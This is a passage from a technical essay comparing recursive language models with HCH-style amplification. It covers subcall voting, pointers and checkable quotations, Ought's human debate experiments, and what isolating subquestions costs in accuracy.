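| Task | GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, Alizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, Alizadeh and colleagues |
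|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On the first two tasks, the effect of subcalls changes direction between the papers for both models. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so a difference of six points is three questions, and most of these changes could be due to chance. On OOLONG, subcalls helped in all four comparisons. This makes sense because code alone can't sort OOLONG's questions by meaning.

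The size of the gain on OOLONG is less certain. GPT-5 without subcalls scored 36.0 in one paper and 50.5 in the other. Alizadeh and colleagues had a model judge the final answers, which may account for part of the difference.

### Details that every call leaves out

None of this recovers details that are missing because the question didn't ask for them. Three subcalls that read maintenance report 31 will all correctly return "No problem found", so the vote will be unanimous, but the answer will still omit the second test and the batch number.

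Voting can even remove a detail that a single call might have passed on. Suppose a child has a 20% chance of mentioning the second test anyway, because it seems slightly unusual. With three children, the chance that at least two mention it is only 10%, so a majority vote makes the loss more likely. If the root keeps everything any child mentions, the chance rises to 49%, but the root also keeps everything any child invents. If each child adds a false item to 2% of its reports, the combined report contains one about 6% of the time. Voting therefore suits questions with one right answer, while a list of possible dangers should start from the union of the reports, with individual items checked afterwards.

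Repeating the subcalls can reveal a danger that only shows when two documents are read together, provided the repeats change which documents each child reads. If the code sorts the file by component, reports 31 and 77 may land in the same chunk because both concern seals, and the child can then detect that the seal could fail. The code can also shuffle the 100 maintenance reports into ten random chunks of ten, so that the root doesn't have to pick the right grouping. Two particular reports share a chunk in one shuffle out of eleven on average, so 25 shuffles have a 91% chance of bringing them together at least once. The children would read 2.5 million words in total, about a quarter of what they would read to check every pair.

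A majority vote over the 25 shuffles would discard the discovery, because in most of them no subcall receives both documents. The root therefore has to follow up every alarm, including the false ones. If each of the 250 subcalls raises a false alarm 2% of the time, the root will have about five false alarms to check.

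## References back to the source text, in HCH and in programs

When every subcall leaves out the same detail, the root can get it only from the text itself. A child can return a pointer that shows its parent where to look. For maintenance report 17, the child's report could be "Relief valve reset and working (maintenance report 17, line 12)". The summary still omits the 9 bar figure, but the root can now find it by opening line 12.

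### Passing on text that nobody has read

Ought's taxonomy of amplification schemes introduces pointers because, without them, people in the tree have to spell out everything they pass to each other. Nobody could ask the first person to sort a list of a million entries, since she couldn't read it in 15 minutes. With pointers, she receives the request "Sort #1", where #1 stands for the list. She can expand #1 or pass it to an assistant unread. If the program stores the list as one entry and a pointer to the rest, expanding #1 shows her only that entry and the pointer. A program can store a book the same way, as a few sentences and a pointer to what follows. Answers can contain pointers too, so the tree can return a sorted list that no single person has read.

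In a recursive language model (RLM), the variable that holds the input serves as the reference to the source text. The root's code can send, for example, characters 50,000 to 60,000 to a subcall without printing them.

Some of Ought's schemes give the parent options that the root of a usual RLM lacks. In one, the parent also receives a pointer to the child as it was when it answered, and can send it a follow-up question. A real person's state of mind can't be stored, so another worker would continue from the child's written notes.

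References can also point from a child to its parent's workspace, so that the child can look up what the parent needs. The child with maintenance report 52 returned "6 bar" because its prompt mentioned only "the pump". With access to the engineer's question, it could have compared the equipment numbers and replied "not found".

Another scheme keeps every workspace open after its answer is sent. If somebody later corrects the answer, the system marks the parent's workspace as out of date, and somebody has to revise it. In an RLM, a total that the code computed from an old report stays wrong until the root runs the code again.

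### What the root can do with a pointer

In an RLM, the root's code can usually match each report to its chunk, because it made the subcalls in order. But the program can easily lose this information. In one worked example from Zhang and colleagues' system prompt, the code prints each answer with its chunk number for the root, then joins the answers without the numbers and sends them to a final subcall for merging. That subcall can't match the answers to their chunks, and at the default recursion depth it couldn't open the source anyway, because only the root has a programming session.

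When the root does have the pointers, their usefulness depends on what the summaries mention. The summaries "Relief valve reset and working" and "Shaft seal replaced, no leaks" leave out the pressures, but they name two parts whose pressures have to be compatible. A root with some knowledge of pumps has a reason to open both documents, and would find that the valve opens at 9 bar but the seal is rated for only 7 bar.

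The two documents about batch K4 are harder to handle, because the answer "No problem found (maintenance report 31)" gives the root no reason to open that document rather than any of the other 99.

Access to the text still makes this danger easier to find, because only one of the two children has to mention the batch. A root that had only the children's answers would need both to mention it. Suppose the child with maintenance report 77 returns "Other pump, but seals from batch K4 fail after retesting". The root can search the whole file for "K4", which leads it to report 31 and the second test. If the code looks up every batch number that any child mentions, a mention by the other child would work too. If each child independently has a 20% chance of mentioning the batch, at least one does so 36% of the time, but both do so only 4% of the time.

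### Quotations that code can check

A child can also support its report with an exact quotation and its position in the source text. Code compares the quotation with the characters at that position, which needs no model call and takes almost no time. If the child claims that maintenance report 85 contains the words "pressure test passed", the comparison fails because the technician postponed the test and those words aren't in the report. The code should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks so that it doesn't reject accurate quotations.

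This check catches invented text, including values a child supplied from memory, but not misleading selection. If the technician wrote "Pressure test postponed, no gauge", the child could quote only "Pressure test" and report a pass. The code can make this harder by extending each quotation to the whole sentence.

A near match also passes the check, because the statement that a relief valve opens at 6 bar does appear in maintenance report 52. The position is more useful here than the quotation, because the root can use it to print the top of the document and read the equipment number.

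A child also cannot quote anything to support "not found" or "No problem found". When the root searched 100 documents for the valve's opening pressure, about 97 of the replies were negative like these, so quotations would have let the code check only the other three or so.

### People who judged by quotations alone

Before language models could do this work, Ought used human participants to test how far accurate quotations can replace reading the text. Its first group experiments were seven one-hour sessions in which groups of 7 to 10 people broke down questions, mostly from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Ought (2018) called the sessions exploratory and didn't present them as substantial evidence.

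Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a more demanding design, in which a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, had read the whole review and each proposed an answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question a new judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. The rules guaranteed that every quotation and its position were genuine.

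After months of testing, Ought hadn't shown that the judges could reliably pick the honest answer. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and let them vote. The trees also grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never answered the top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

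Ought (2020) simplified the task. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. At least four people judged each step without seeing the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the result depended on how strict the rule for passing a step was. Under one rule, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Ought chose that rule afterwards, using the same 49 arguments, so that result is probably too favourable. Under another reasonable rule, the procedure accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones.

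Ought examined those nine mistakes and found that in eight of them, the judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so could not state that evidence was missing.

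In other cases, a genuine quotation gave the wrong impression. One false claim was that a film's activists were high-school students, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review showed in several places that they were older, for example by mentioning that one had graduated from college. This evidence was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a quotation could have only about 200.

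These experiments are harsher than an RLM in one way, because an expert was trying to make the false claims look true, and a child that reads a maintenance report usually isn't doing that. But a judge who doesn't notice missing evidence fails in the same way as a root that reads "Relief valve reset and working" and doesn't request the pressure. Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals in plain words so that she could point out missing evidence.

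### Variables, records and files

A program can also store a child's result and pass on a reference to it.

The simplest reference is a variable name. If the code has built a list of 10,000 pairs, the root can return the variable that contains it, and the answer can be longer than any model's context window. This prevents copying errors and truncated printouts, but it doesn't correct mistakes already in the list. The root also has to use the variable, which Qwen3-Coder failed to do with its finished list of pairs.

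Each child can report in a structured record with fixed fields, such as the part, the pressure, the batch number, the number of tests and the position in the text. Code can then merge the records, much as λ-RLM's fixed operators do, so the children don't have to recognise the danger themselves. The code can compare the pressures from maintenance reports 17 and 62 and find that 9 bar is more than 7. It can also group the entries from reports 31 and 77 by batch and find both under K4.

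Records protect against omissions that somebody foresaw. If the record for a relief valve has no pressure, the code can detect the gap and start another subcall, while the same gap is harder to notice in a sentence like "Relief valve reset and working". But records don't correct misreadings, and they can't hold a detail that fits no field. If the sign of danger was a technician's remark that the pump "sounded odd", a form with fields for pressures and batches would lose it.

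Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a web search and several subagents that carry it out in parallel. Anthropic recommends, mainly for code, reports and data visualisations, that subagents save their full work to files and return only short references. The lead agent then doesn't have to retell the work, which Anthropic compares to a "game of telephone", or use tokens to copy it.

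The method could also preserve a child's doubts. If the child that returned "9" for the valve's pressure had saved its notes, the root could open them and learn that the gauge may have been reading high. But the notes would contain only what the child noticed, so the root would still need a pointer to the original document to find anything the child missed.

Anthropic bases its recommendation on its experience building the system and reports no measurement of how much information the files preserve. It reports that a lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test. But it also found that token use explained 80% of the differences in performance on a web search benchmark, so much of the advantage may come from using more tokens.

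The system adds citations at the end, when a separate agent reads the finished report and the documents and finds a passage for each claim. This is convenient, but a claim written without a source may then be cited to a passage that merely resembles it. If each child returns its quotation together with the claim, code can check the quotation before anyone relies on it.

A child that works with images can't return a quotation, but it can return other evidence. Suppose it counts the valves in a photograph of the plant and returns the outline of each one along with the total. A verification subcall could then look for outlines that enclose something other than a valve, though the subcall still has to interpret them correctly.

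### Choosing which pointers to follow

The root can't open every report in full. Suppose the plant's file grows to 5,000 maintenance reports, and each child returns a 20-word summary, or about 27 tokens. The summaries take up 135,000 of the 272,000 tokens in GPT-5's context window, which leaves room for about 100 full reports, or 2% of the file.

The root has to choose that 2% based on the summaries. If reports 31 and 77 both have the summary "No problem found", they are no more likely to be among the 100 than any other two, and the chance that the root opens both is about 1 in 2,500. The root could have children reread the other documents, but then it would be relying on the children's short reports again.

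Code can search all 5,000 documents without filling the context window, as long as the root knows what to search for. An exact name, date or batch number is therefore more useful in a short report than a general description. "Seal K4, second test" is only slightly longer than "No problem found", and it gives the code two terms to look up.

People have the same difficulty when their time is short. In 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems and solved four. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to the next person. In the longest chain, a one-line bug was still in the code when it reached the last of 41 people. All of them could open the code and read that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the problem and also find the mistake. Ought didn't compare the relay with people working alone,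 and many problems received little work, so the four solutions don't show how much the time limit hurt performance.

### The dispute over error correction in HCH

HCH has far more labour available than any program, so its supporters hope that it can find its own mistakes. johnswentworth, who wrote the LessWrong research agenda *The Plan*, predicted in an online discussion that HCH would fail for the same reasons as real bureaucracies. A commenter, Joe, objected that people in a bureaucracy have different aims, while everyone in HCH shares the same unselfish values. johnswentworth replied that most people in bureaucracies mean well too. In his experience, bureaucracies fail mainly because people rarely find good new ways to divide a problem. He added that people can't judge specialised work without some background in the field.

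Joe accepted most of this but thought it showed that HCH is inefficient, not incapable. HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort avoiding mistakes. Instead of dividing the question, the person at the top could forward it unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches and criticise each other. At every step, people could ask whether they had understood the task, follow pointers back to their parent's context, and have several others repeat the work. Joe saw no strong reason to expect a tree of careful people to give a confident wrong answer instead of admitting that the question is too hard.

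johnswentworth's reply is that some kinds of work can't be delegated. Suppose someone can't distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fraud. She could ask an assistant to choose, but then she has to judge whether the assistant can tell the difference, for which she lacks the background too. Another layer of assistants leaves her with the same problem. He makes a similar argument about the question itself. If the person at the top doesn't manage to convey what she wants, nobody below her has a better source for it. In software companies, he says, a manager can explain the whole problem without dividing it, and the programmers will still often build the wrong thing.

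Joe expected a hand-picked team with good tools to find and fix these problems, perhaps after a couple of weeks with access to HCH. johnswentworth answered that the team couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. If HCH fails to ask an important question and the team doesn't know the question is important, nothing in HCH's answer will reveal the gap. He conceded that people's own reasoning has the same weakness, but said they have no alternative to using it.

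In a later discussion, another commenter asked why experience with companies should apply to HCH, since companies have to pay their staff, who have competing interests. johnswentworth replied that he had seen serious coordination problems even in startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He also argued that a very large tree would produce some messages that are persuasive but wrong, and that people would pass the most persuasive ones upwards. If so, more redundancy could make the problem worse by producing more of these messages.

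The two sides are strongest on different kinds of mistake. Joe's remedies work when the missing information exists somewhere in the tree. The child that confused two pumps could have followed a pointer to the engineer's question and found the equipment number. The remedies don't work if the engineer typed the wrong equipment number, because every team would then study the wrong pump, however carefully it worked. A careful team in the tree might notice that this pump is already running and ask the engineer what she meant, but otherwise only she can correct the mistake.

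The argument about experts is too general. As Ought pointed out when it moved to judging answers, checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a finished grid without knowing whether its author is an expert. The argument applies when no step has a simple check, such as when two metallurgists disagree about whether retesting weakens a seal. Ought's judges were in roughly this position with their two experts, and they hadn't become reliable. But they had little time and small trees, so the experiments can't show what a much larger tree could do.

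RLM runs provide some evidence about mistakes made by the root. On OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues found that roots often recovered from a bad first attempt at dividing the task, although the first attempt still mattered for the overall score. A root can recover from such a mistake because the output of its code may show that something went wrong. If the root misunderstands the question, its code runs normally but answers the wrong question, so the output doesn't reveal the mistake.

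Joe was less confident about trained systems that imitate HCH, since they couldn't run such elaborate structures. The same reservation applies to RLMs. A root that makes 100 subcalls can use 99 of them for checking only if it does the original task with a single call.

### What isolation cost an early model

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic measured what happens when a model answers subquestions without seeing the whole problem (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, comparing ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of using subquestions. In the first, the model asked and answered all the subquestions in a single context. In the second, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, as the children of an RLM do.

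| Method | Correct answers | Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | Answers that changed after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 | 33.6% |

Dividing the question into subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but moving them into separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8. The second drop occurred partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. When such a subquestion failed, the model might repeat it without adding the missing information. A pointer to the parent's context would address this problem.

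Isolation also helped when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points with separate contexts, compared with 21.3 points for step-by-step reasoning. The contexts that answered the subquestions did not contain the suggestion.

For an RLM, the last column indicates both how faithful the reasoning is and how easily a wrong subanswer changes the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted mistakes in the written reasoning to test whether the model really used it. The final answer changed most often with separate contexts, so by that measure they gave the most faithful reasoning. But a model that depends on its subanswers also depends on the wrong ones, and a planted mistake changed the answer three and a half times as often with separate contexts as with step-by-step reasoning.

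The model is now several generations old, and current models write much better subquestions, so the 3.8 points are a poor guide to how much isolation hurts performance today. The trade-off should remain, because a context that excludes a misleading suggestion can also exclude a fact the child needs.

### Failures of the tree and failures of the models

Some failures of RLMs come from dividing the work and would also occur in HCH. Others come from current models and the programs around them.

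| Failure | Would it happen in HCH? |
|---|---|
| Two documents reveal a danger only when read together | Yes, if no person reads both |
| The user's question doesn't express what she means | Yes, because every person works from the same words |
| Several calls misread the same sentence | Yes, because the people are copies of one person |
| Small error rates add up over many calls | Yes, which is why Christiano proposed reliability amplification |
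| A child invents a value that its chunk doesn't contain | Rarely, if the person is careful and may answer "not found" |
| A child doesn't know the user's question | Only if the design gives it no pointer to its parent |
| The code crashes, or the root returns the wrong variable | No, unless the people also have to write code |
| Accuracy falls as the text gets longer | In another form, because a person runs out of time |

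Better models should reduce invented values and coding errors, and better programs can pass on the user's question, but neither removes the failures in the first three rows.

For the first row, HCH has one advantage over an RLM. A person can use as many copies of herself as she needs, so she could have them read every pair of maintenance reports and every group of three. But someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through fewer than four reports in 15 minutes. If a danger depends on details in ten reports, no single copy can read them all in that time, and somebody has to decide which details to pass on.
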